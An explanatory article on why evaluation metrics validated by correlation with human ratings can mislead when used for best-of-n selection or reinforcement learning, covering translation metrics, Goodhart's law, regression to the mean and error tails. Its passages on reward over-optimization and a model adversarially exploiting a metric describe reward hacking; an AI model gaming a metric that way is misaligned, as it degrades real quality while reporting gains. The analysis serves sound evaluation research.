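# Why high correlation with human judgments does not make an evaluation metric safe to optimize

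## What does it mean to validate a metric by correlation, and to optimize it?

An evaluation metric is a function that takes machine output, such as a translation, a summary or a clip of synthetic speech, and returns a number meant to represent its quality. People use metrics because careful human judgment is slow and expensive. Before relying on a metric, researchers usually check that its scores rise and fall with the scores human raters give to the same outputs, and they report the agreement as a correlation coefficient. Many teams then also use the metric to choose which outputs to keep, or to train the model that produces them. A correlation coefficient only partly measures the properties a metric needs for these uses.

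Google's machine translation metric, MetricX-24, is a language model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict the ratings people give to translations. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that the metric puts 65 of 66 pairs of English–German translation systems (98.5%) in the same order as human raters do, even without a reference translation to compare against. Because the metric is so good at telling better systems from worse ones, the obvious next step is to build a system that scores well on it.

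Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes such a system. The team generated 128 translations of each source text with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and used MetricX to pick the best. They fine-tuned the open Gemma 3 models on these selected translations and some human translations, then applied reinforcement learning with MetricX as one of five rewards. MetricX scores improved in all 55 language pairs tested. Professional translators then compared the largest new model with its predecessor in ten pairs. They found it better in seven and about level in the two with German as the target language. It was worse from Japanese to English, where the average error penalty rose from 11.6 to 13.4, which Google attributed to mistranslated names.

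Changes in the metric mostly agreed with human ratings, but in one of the ten language pairs they didn't. Training used five rewards and a supervised stage, so the Japanese result can't be attributed to MetricX alone. English to German is more instructive because the validation figure above comes from that pair. Its MetricX penalty fell by about a quarter, from 1.63 to 1.19, while the human penalty, measured on a different test set, went from 2.2 to 2.3.

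The practice is common. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) justifies using the metric XCOMET-XXL as a training reward partly by its "high correlation with human assessments". The team also added a separate reward for terminology, which they thought XCOMET might miss, and a penalty for repetition, because their models' output became repetitive late in training. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains translation models on metrics from the same COMET family. A metric used this way is called a reward model, though Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that metrics and reward models serve the same purpose.

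### Three coefficients

Validating a metric starts with collecting human judgments of quality. WMT, the main machine translation conference, has run a contest for metrics since 2008. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes how the human scores are produced. Professional translators or trained raters highlight each error in a translation and grade it. A major error adds 5 points to the translation's penalty, a minor one adds 1, a small punctuation slip adds 0.1, and a text too garbled to analyze gets 25. In practice, "true quality" means careful judgments like these, although they also contain noise because usually only one rater scores each text.

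The metric then scores the same translations, and a coefficient between −1 and 1 summarizes how well the two lists match. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For metric scores $m_i$ and human scores $h_i$ with means $\bar m$ and $\bar h$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps and measures only how well the two orderings agree. Kendall's coefficient is the number of output pairs that the metric and humans order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.2 means that the metric and humans agree on 60% of pairs. Pairwise accuracy, which WMT has recently preferred, is that percentage.

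The three can disagree badly. Suppose five translations get these penalties:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human penalty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 25 |
| Metric penalty | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

Pearson's coefficient is 0.98, Spearman's is 0 and Kendall's is −0.2. The metric ranks the ruined translation, E, last, but it ranks the other four in exactly the reverse of the correct order. It works for filtering out disasters, but anyone who uses it to pick the best translation gets D, the worst of the four acceptable ones.

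All three coefficients are also unaffected by any error that every output shares, so adding ten points to every metric score would not change them.

### Three levels

The same coefficient also means different things depending on what counts as a data point.

In a system-level correlation, each point is a whole system. The researcher averages each system's human scores and metric scores over the test set, then correlates the averages across perhaps a dozen or two systems. In an output-level correlation (also called segment-level or instance-level), each point is a single output, and researchers usually pool the outputs of all the systems. A within-input correlation is an output-level correlation among candidates for the same input. In translation, for example, the researcher computes the coefficient separately for each source sentence, across its competing translations, and averages the results.

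Agreement with human judgments is usually lower for single translations than for whole systems. For the version of MetricX-24 that uses reference translations, Juraska and colleagues report a Chinese–English Pearson coefficient of 0.89 between systems and 0.37 over pooled single translations. The reference-free version ranked English–German systems almost perfectly, but it correctly ordered 59.5% of pairs of translations of the same source text. This measure also credits correctly predicted ties, so the score shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. On the following year's English–German test set, declaring every pair a tie would have scored 42.9%.

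A metric can have a respectable pooled correlation with human judgments even if it cannot distinguish between translations of the same sentence. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) compares 26 metrics from the 2024 contest, including a decoy that takes only the source text as input. The decoy's pooled Pearson coefficient is 0.262, higher than the 0.149 of BLEU, the classic metric that counts overlapping words. Some sentences are hard for every system to translate, and predicting that difficulty is enough to produce the decoy's pooled correlation. Its within-input correlation is 0.000 because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score.

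The choice of level can even change which kind of metric performs best. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at judging whole systems, but that older reference-based metrics beat them on single segments.

Validation studies have traditionally reported correlation at one of the two levels described in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025), segment or system. The term "segment level" does not specify whether scores were pooled across source segments, but some recent papers do. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) follows contest rules that compute Kendall's coefficient for each source segment and then average the results, with a separate system-level measure. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) gives both the per-sentence and the pooled Kendall coefficients.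 When a paper says only that a metric "correlates well with human judgment", it is worth checking which of these correlations it reports.

### Three ways to optimize

Every optimization method starts with a model that can produce many outputs for one input, some more probable than others. The base distribution is the model's distribution over these outputs before anyone applies the metric.

Best-of-n, the simplest method, draws n outputs for an input, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It needs no training, only more computation when the model is used. Google's selection from 128 translations is best-of-n, with the selected translations saved as training data.

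Minimum Bayes risk decoding also draws a set of candidates, but it uses a metric that compares two texts. Each candidate is scored against all the others as if they were reference translations, and the one with the highest average wins:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} M(y, y')$$

Here $C$ is the set of candidates and $M(y,y')$ is the metric's score for $y$ with $y'$ as the reference. The selected candidate is the one closest on average to the rest, as measured by $M$.

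Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) describes a common recipe for translation, group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of translations for each source text, and each translation gets a reward $r_i$, here a metric score combined with some rule-based checks. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes translations with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable, using a clipping rule to keep each update small.

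Subtracting the mean removes whatever the metric adds equally to every translation of a sentence, so the source-only decoy would teach the model nothing. Because of the division, a group of almost equally good translations produces adjustments as large as those from a group of very unequal ones. If the small score differences between almost equally good translations are noise, the model trains on that noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

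The recipe also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

which averages, over the trained model's own outputs, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. Training maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity. In the plain version of that objective, without clipping or rescaled rewards, the best possible model takes each output's starting probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales the results to sum to one. A small $\beta$ lets high-scoring outputs take over, and a large one keeps the model close to where it began. The penalty contains no information about quality. It only limits how far the metric's scores can move the model.

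KL divergence is also a rough measure of the amount of optimization. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ when there are no ties, so choosing from 128 candidates gives about 3.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In work from the GPT-3 period, OpenAI could typically take reinforcement learning to around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Reaching the same KL divergence with best-of-n would have taken about 60,000 samples per input. Over-optimization is the stage past this point, when the metric still rises but true quality falls. KL divergence is an imperfect measure because OpenAI also found that, at the same small KL divergence, best-of-n achieves more improvement than reinforcement learning.

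All of these methods act on single outputs. Best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk decoding choose among candidates for one input, and reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of particular outputs according to their own scores. MetricX ranks systems well by their average scores, but these methods don't use those averages. In 2024, WMT organizers Freitag and colleagues likewise scored metrics separately on ranking systems and on ranking translations of one source text, because reranking and fine-tuning depend on the second.

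### Goodhart's law

The general worry is much older than these methods. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern is apt to break down when policymakers start using it as a means of control. The popular version says that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen:

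- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for its noise.
- Extremal: selection reaches cases unlike those in which anyone observed the relation between metric and goal.
- Causal: an intervention raises the metric by a route that does not pass through the goal, or breaks the link between them.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the metric.

The argument about evaluation metrics relies mostly on the regressional and extremal kinds. A metric's error is its score minus true quality, on the same scale. An output with an unusually high score probably has both high quality and a positive error, so quality rises less than the score does. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, where the error is random noise, selecting for high scores still improves the goal on average, though the measure overstates the gain. The popular slogan is therefore too strong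 for that case.

There is no such assurance for extremal failures. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two kinds of failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It considers extremal failures harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply as optimization gets stronger. A correlation measured on ordinary translations is weak evidence of how well the metric scores strange ones that no system in the validation set produced.

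The other two kinds, causal and adversarial, matter less here for practical reasons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example in which answer length may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. In the paper's experiments, such a case would look much like the regressional kind. The paper leaves out adversarial effects because its models were too weak to manipulate a metric deliberately, though it describes this as plausible for later systems. That exclusion was based on the models of 2022 and has held up less well than the rest of the paper.

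A metric is safe to optimize if optimizing it by the intended method and by the intended amount leaves true quality higher than before and makes no serious failure more common. The definition specifies method and amount because a metric may be fine for picking the best of four outputs but harmful after a long training run. It includes failures because average quality can improve while a rare and costly mistake becomes more common. TranslateGemma's English-to-Italian results meet the requirement on average quality, with the human penalty down from 2.5 to 1.8, but an average cannot show whether any serious failure became more common. The Japanese-to-English results fail the quality requirement, and the mistranslated names are the kind of mistake covered by the condition on failures.

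## Why can a metric rank systems correctly and still misjudge single outputs?

A system's score is an average over hundreds or thousands of outputs, and averaging removes most of a metric's random error. An optimizer that picks one output for one input relies on individual scores, which still contain that error.

### One metric, two correlations

Suppose a researcher compares many translation systems whose true mean qualities have a standard deviation of 1 point. Candidate translations of any one source text vary more in quality, with a standard deviation of 5 points, because even a good system sometimes translates badly. The metric's score for each translation is the translation's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The errors are independent of quality and of each other.

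When a score is quality plus independent error, the correlation between score and quality depends only on the two standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{quality}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}}$$

For candidates for one input, this gives the within-input correlation:

$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{5^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.45$$

For systems, the researcher averages over 1,000 outputs each. The average of 1,000 independent errors has a variance of $10^2/1000 = 0.1$. The systems' average qualities have a variance of $1^2 = 1$, plus $5^2/1000 = 0.025$ because some systems happen to do a little better or worse than usual on this test set. So

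$$r_{\text{system}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.025}{1.025 + 0.1}} \approx 0.95$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the same metric, with the same errors, puts about 90% of system pairs in the right order but only 65% of pairs of candidate outputs for the same input. Selecting candidates by score would still improve true quality, but only by a fifth as much as the score rises.

The system-level correlation also depends on the size of the test set. It would be 0.75 with 100 outputs per system and above 0.999 with 100,000, while the within-input correlation would stay at 0.45. A researcher can therefore raise a metric's system-level correlation just by scoring more text.

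### How much a metric says about one output

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) measured the same gap in real data in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They collected about 10,000 crowdsourced judgments of machine-written summaries and answers to questions. Workers checked each answer against the source paragraphs and highlighted the text that supported their verdict. The metric was ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference answer.

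ROUGE-L ranked question-answering systems much as people did, but across one system's answers to different questions, its scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with human judgments. Most of the disagreement came from good answers. Workers accepted 1,100 of 1,455 distinct answers, but ROUGE-L scored 815 of the accepted answers below 0.5. A correct definition of onomatopoeia scored 0.23 because its wording differed from the reference. A wrong answer about when a pregnant woman can first feel the fetus move scored a perfect 1.0 because the reference contained the same mistake.

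The researchers then asked how much human labelling such a metric could save. In their method, people judge a random sample of a system's outputs while the metric scores all of them. If the sample's metric scores are higher than the overall average, the sample was probably a lucky one, and the method lowers the human average to compensate. The correction is only as good as the metric's ability to predict individual judgments. The number of judgments needed falls by a factor of

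$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

where $\rho$ is the output-level correlation and $\gamma$ is the variance from disagreement among raters, divided by the variance in true quality. For answer correctness $\gamma$ was 0.95, so a correlation of 0.31 gives a factor of 1.05, a saving of about 5%. Measured savings across tasks and systems were 7–13%. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method can guarantee more from a metric with the same correlation.

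*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to comparing two systems on the same inputs. When there is plenty of unlabelled text, the share of human labelling saved is roughly the square of the correlation, across inputs, between the two systems' difference in human score and their difference in metric score. For the invented metric this is 0.45², or about 20%, so humans would still have to do four fifths of the labelling despite its system-level correlation of 0.95. The paper reports these savings for 25 to 35 metrics on each of six WMT datasets. The resulting rankings differed substantially from those based on system-level agreement and were closer to those based on single segments.

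Low output-level correlations are partly due to rater error, so they can make a metric look worse than it is. In the invented example, suppose one rater scores each translation, with an error as large as the real variation among candidates. The measured within-input correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.32, but the system-level one falls only from 0.95 to 0.94, because averaging cancels the raters' errors too. Noise of this size is realistic. Chaganty and colleagues' $\gamma$ of 0.95 means that rater error was about as large as the real variation. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that when ten professional annotators scored the same translations from 0 to 100, their scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points.

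### Different winners at different levels

The amount of random error differs between metrics, so the best metric for ranking systems may be mediocre at ranking outputs. The 2025 WMT evaluation contest had clear examples. The figures below, from Lavie, are averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The system-level measure is a version of pairwise accuracy that also accounts for statistical certainty. The segment-level measure is the same tie-crediting pairwise accuracy as in the MetricX-24 results above.

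| | Systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3), no reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3), with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1, with reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF, with reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Source-only decoy | 0.509 | 0.193 |

YiSi-1 uses a small, older language model to compare the meanings of words in the translation and the reference. chrF only counts the character sequences the two texts share.

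Access to a reference translation probably explains much of these older metrics' lead on single segments. TASER, which prompts a reasoning model to assess translations, gained 0.05 on single segments when it was given a reference and nearly matched chrF. Lavie also points to unusually difficult source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages, but leaves the result largely unexplained.

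The metrics' scores also depended on which systems were in the contest. Some teams had tuned their translation systems on automatic metrics. When the organizers repeated the system-level analysis without the systems likely to have done this, the score of COMET-22, a popular metric trained on human ratings, rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The score of YiSi-1, which teams were unlikely to have used for tuning, barely changed.

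The older metrics lost their advantage on single segments in 2026. In the results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.735 on single segments and chrF scored 0.601. These segment scores aren't comparable with those for 2025 because the contest had switched to a different segment-level measure. For ranking systems, chrF was still close behind, at 0.890 against 0.920 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order of some metrics also still differed between the two levels, with COMET-22 slightly ahead of chrF on single segments but behind it on systems.

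### A few very bad systems

In the invented example, the systems' qualities were spread evenly around an average. Real contests often include one or two systems far worse than the rest. Almost any metric gives these systems low scores, and they strongly affect Pearson's coefficient, as the ruined translation did in the earlier five-translation table.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, checked how much this had affected the 2019 WMT results. For each language pair they measured how far each system's human score lay from the median, in units of a robust version of the standard deviation, and removed systems more than 2.5 units away. English to German had 22 systems, and two of them were outliers. These are the system-level Pearson correlations with and without them:

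| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 compares a translation directly with the source text instead of a reference. Its high correlation of 0.92 with human judgments came entirely from giving two bad systems low scores. Among the other 20 systems, its scores had no linear relation to quality. When Mathur and colleagues drew random sets of ten systems, every metric they examined had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the worst system was in the set.

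Outliers can also make a metric look too weak. In Gujarati-to-English translation, YiSi-2 gave a poor system a high score, and removing that system raised the correlation from −0.57 to 0.82. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend removing outliers before computing the coefficient, but warn against reporting only that result, because a bad system with a high score is evidence against a metric.

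After the removal, the few remaining systems are close in quality, so correlations become very unstable. For German-to-English translation, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores across the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 across the top four. Such small samples could partly explain the earlier worry that metrics fail on the strongest systems.

### Errors that every system shares

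A metric's average error for a system has three parts: random noise, a bias toward or against that system, and a bias that applies equally to all systems. Averaging over more data removes the noise but not the two systematic biases.

Researchers can detect a metric's bias toward particular systems by comparing its scores with human judgments. Gao and colleagues tested GEMBA, which prompts a large language model to score translations, by estimating the difference in quality between two systems from its scores alone. The 95% confidence intervals were very narrow because GEMBA had scored so much text, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

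A bias that applies equally to all systems is harder to find because it cannot change their order. For example, a metric might add two points to every formal translation, whether or not formality suits the text. If every system writes formally half the time, each average rises by one point and the ranking stays the same. But if two translations of the same sentence are equally good and only one is formal, the formal one scores two points higher. An optimizer that selects outputs by this metric will produce more formal text, even though the system-level correlation did not reveal the bias.

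A system ranking also can't show how a metric handles mistakes that no system in the pool makes. In 2025 several WMT systems produced the wrong language variety or script, for example Serbian in Latin letters when the task asked for Cyrillic. The automatic filter that chose systems for human evaluation hadn't flagged any major problem with them. Lavie measured how well metrics could identify catastrophic translations, which a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. On the F1 scale, which combines missed cases and false alarms, a second human rater scored 86% for Serbian. The best automatic method scored 74%, and MetricX-25, a later version of the metric that Google optimized, scored 49%. If every system had used the right script, comparing them could not have revealed this weakness.

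Checking one metric against another catches only some errors. Mathur and colleagues compared the decisions of five quite different metrics on 1,362 pairs of systems. More than half of each metric's errors were errors all the others also made.

Averages can also hide serious errors that affect few outputs. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, replaced every "woman" with "man" in human-written image captions, and BLEU fell only from 19.96 to 19.63. Replacing every "a" with a placeholder, which does far less damage to the meaning, cut BLEU to 9.20. A system that always described women as men would therefore lose almost none of its average score, even though each of those captions would be false.

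### Correlations that rest on a side feature

A metric may also agree with people because it measures something that usually accompanies quality. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested this for reference-free metrics in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. Two of these metrics, FactCC and DAE, are trained models that estimate whether a summary is faithful to the article. Because summaries that copy long passages word for word are usually faithful, the paper compared both metrics with "density", the average length of the copied passages. Density alone can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

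The human ratings covered summaries from 16 systems. FactCC's output-level correlation was 0.36 with these ratings and 0.59 with density. DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did. If density's correlation with the ratings was also 0.38, then among summaries with the same density, DAE's correlation with the ratings would be only about 0.15.

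Density ranked 81% of pairs of systems correctly, DAE 80% and FactCC 79%. Among only the systems that people rated as highly faithful and that copied little, a group that included the best systems of the time, density fell to 40% and the two trained metrics, DAE and FactCC, fell to 38%, all worse than chance.

Any group of similar systems should show some decline. But Durmus and colleagues also trained a new metric in a way that discouraged it from encoding density. It scored 59% within the group and 85% over all pairs, while an otherwise identical metric without this training scored 28% and 78%. Reliance on copying therefore probably caused much of the failure.

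The same study found similar patterns in dialogue metrics. On one dataset, USL-H had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings and 0.51 with response length. MAUDE had a correlation of 0.30 with human ratings and 0.37 with a measure based on perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. On a second dataset, a simple combination of length and perplexity predicted human ratings better than any of the trained metrics.

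The side feature can even be resemblance to the metric's own model. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, point out that a reference-free metric implicitly defines a text generator, because it needs only an input and an output, and for every input some output must get the highest score. They searched for these top-scoring outputs and used them as if they were reference translations or summaries. Systems whose outputs were more similar to them scored higher, with an average correlation of 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE, both translation metrics, and 0.88 for QuestEval, a summarization metric.

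Prism-src scores a translation by the probability a particular translation model assigns to it, so that model's mistakes carry over into the scores. The German word "Kater" means both a tomcat and a hangover. For a sentence about a man with a hangover, Prism-src scored the correct human translation at −1.6 and a version in which he has "one powerful cat" at −0.4, where higher is better. From German to English, it scored the human translations below those of all but one of the systems in the contest.

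Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge a finding that seems to contradict theirs. In 2021 Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high for resembling its own output. Both results can be correct. If better systems also tend to produce translations more like those of Prism-src's model, the bias raises the scores of systems that deserve to rank higher. The ranking then remains accurate even though the metric scores a wrong translation above a correct one.

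## How much of a metric gain is real when the metric's errors are random?

If a metric's errors are random, meaning unrelated to how good an output is, we can use probability theory to calculate how much of a high score reflects quality and how much is error. Most metrics give the same text the same score every time, so scoring it again won't remove these errors.

### Regression to the mean

For the invented metric from the previous section, a candidate's score $m$ is its quality $q$, with a standard deviation of 5 points, plus an independent error $e$ that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. Because of that independence, the covariance between quality and score is simply the variance of quality. If both parts also follow normal distributions, the expected quality at a given score lies on a straight line. Its slope is that covariance divided by the variance of the scores:

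$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(m-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average quality. The slope is 25/125, or 0.2, which is also the square of the within-input correlation of 0.45. A translation that scores 10 points above average is therefore expected to be only 2 points better than average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The gain from best-of-n follows directly. Let $a_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The scores have a standard deviation $\sigma_m$ of 11.2 points, so the best of $n$ scores lies on average $\sigma_m a_n$ above the mean. Multiplying by the slope, which is $r^2$, gives the gain in quality:

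$$\text{quality gain} = r^2\,\sigma_m\,a_n = r\,\sigma_q\,a_n$$

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference page, lists exact values of $a_n$ for up to 200 draws and gives a simulated value for 10,000. For the invented metric they imply these gains:

| n | $a_n$ | Metric gain | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 19.7 | 3.9 |
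| 128 | 2.59 | 29.0 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 43.0 | 8.6 |

Four fifths of the metric gain is noise at every number of candidates n. Quality does improve, but slowly, and going from 16 to 128 candidates adds less than 2 points to it.

A perfect judge would gain $\sigma_q a_n$, so $r$ is the share of the best possible gain that the metric achieves. Choosing from 16 candidates, the metric does slightly worse than a perfect judge choosing from three. It also usually doesn't select the best output. According to the same reference page, a metric needs a correlation of about 0.83 to have an even chance of picking the best of 16, and about 0.91 for the best of 100. For any correlation below 1, that chance shrinks toward 1 in $n$ as $n$ grows, even while the expected quality of the selected output rises.

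Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty follows a similar formula. If scores and quality are normal, the best possible model at a KL divergence of $K$ nats has a quality gain of

$$r\,\sigma_q\sqrt{2K}$$

At 10 nats, the invented metric would rise by 50 points and quality by 10. But 50 points is 4.5 standard deviations, and the starting model would score that far above its average only about once in 250,000 outputs. The formula assumes that errors are still normal that far out, where hardly any validation studies have data.

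### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts see the same effect when choosing between investments or projects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one without bias, with an error whose standard deviation is 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, the expected maximum of three draws, so the analyst expects 0.85 and gets zero. The disappointment comes from choosing the highest estimate, not from bias in any single one.

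The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though less than the original paper reported. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation of the error apart, after finding a mistake in their simulation. At that spacing, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time.

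Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate toward the value that seemed likely beforehand, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. For the invented metric, this would reduce a 20-point lead to 4 points. If the metric is equally reliable for all candidates, the correction doesn't change their order, so best-of-n selects the same output and only the forecast of its quality improves.

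A team therefore shouldn't measure the improvement with the same metric that selected the outputs. For best-of-16, a second metric with independent errors would rise by the real 3.9 points on average. In practice, metrics share many of their errors, as Mathur and colleagues found, so a second metric will often overstate the gain too, though by less.

### Thin and thick tails

Quality always rises with the score in this calculation because the errors are assumed to be normally distributed. Large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, so a very high score is unlikely to come from error alone. Under distributions that produce large errors more often, a very high score can be weak evidence of quality.

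Suppose half the candidates have a quality of 0 and half have a quality of 10, and the error again has a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the odds that a candidate with a certain score has a quality of 10, for three kinds of error. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails on both sides. The third kind, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, has power-law tails, which means the probability of a large error falls only as a power of its size.

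| Score | Normal | Laplace | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 100 | 13,000 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 10⁴³ to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

To reach the same score, a bad candidate needs an error 10 points larger than a good candidate does. Under the normal distribution, those 10 extra points reduce the probability by a larger factor as the score rises. Under the Laplace distribution, they always reduce it by the same factor. Under the power law, they hardly matter once the error is huge, so a score of 1,000 is almost no evidence that a candidate is good. All three metrics still have the same correlation with quality.

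Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the effect of best-of-n on quality depends on how the metric's errors are distributed, assuming quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. As n grows, quality rises toward its maximum if the errors are normal, levels off above the average of unselected outputs if they are Laplace, and eventually falls back to that average if they follow a power law. A higher correlation delays that fall and makes it smaller but doesn't prevent it.

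They also simulated selection from up to 512 candidates. When the errors followed a t-distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell at all six correlations they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the proof shows it must eventually fall.

Real reward models mostly did better. Gui and colleagues examined 13 of them on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were no less likely to be correct than average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With InternLM2-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points, and even picking the higher-scoring of two lowered it. Independent errors can't explain this, because with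 them the higher-scoring of two outputs is on average at least as good as a random one.

Selecting from 32 responses can't reveal much about errors that affect one response in a thousand. A reward model's overall accuracy at ranking responses to the same prompt, which is an ordinary validation measure, was about as good as the new statistic for the top scores at predicting where a cap on n would help.

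### How strictly can one select?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between score and quality among only the outputs whose scores are in the top fraction $\alpha$, and how that correlation changes as $\alpha$ shrinks.

When errors are normally distributed, the correlation falls toward zero very slowly as selection gets stricter. The invented metric's correlation of 0.45 falls to 0.15 within the top 1% of its scores, because those scores are so similar that they predict little of the difference in quality between outputs. The group is still about 6 points better than average, so a low correlation among selected outputs doesn't mean that selecting them was a mistake.

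For exponential errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the score cutoff is above 1, the good and bad outputs that pass it exceed it by the same amount on average. The correlation between score and quality among these outputs is then exactly zero, and raising the cutoff further doesn't improve quality. If the overall correlation is 0.9, average quality levels off at about 0.86.

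Power-law errors can make the correlation between score and quality negative among the top-scoring outputs. The higher the threshold such an error exceeds, the further above it the error is on average. A bad output needs a larger error than a good one to reach the top group, so it typically lands further above the cutoff. Stricter selection then favors the bad outputs and lowers the average quality of what is selected.

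This leads to a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. Selection becomes counterproductive when the fraction kept is smaller than roughly

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{r^2}-1}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude, one shouldn't select more strictly than the top 49%. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. The rule rests on four assumptions:

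- The error is independent of quality.
- The error has a power-law tail, though one thin enough for its variance to be finite.
- Quality has an upper limit, and all values up to that limit are equally common.
- The error is small compared with the variation in quality.

The numbers are also too strict, because the paper treats quality as having a variance of 1, but a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. With that correction, and an error whose probability density falls as the fourth power of its size, average quality peaks at about the top 12% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 4% for 0.99.

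Selecting more strictly than the best cutoff is also less harmful than the rule might suggest. In the corrected example with a correlation of 0.9, average quality is 0.5 without selection, 0.89 at the best cutoff and still 0.77 in the top 1%. It gets close to 0.5 again only at far more extreme cutoffs.

The assumption about quality matters as much as the one about error. If quality also follows a power law, some exceptionally high scores can come from exceptionally good outputs. In one such example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the correlation turns negative only at around the top one in four million. If quality has a thicker tail than the error, the correlation among top scores approaches 1, and the metric becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

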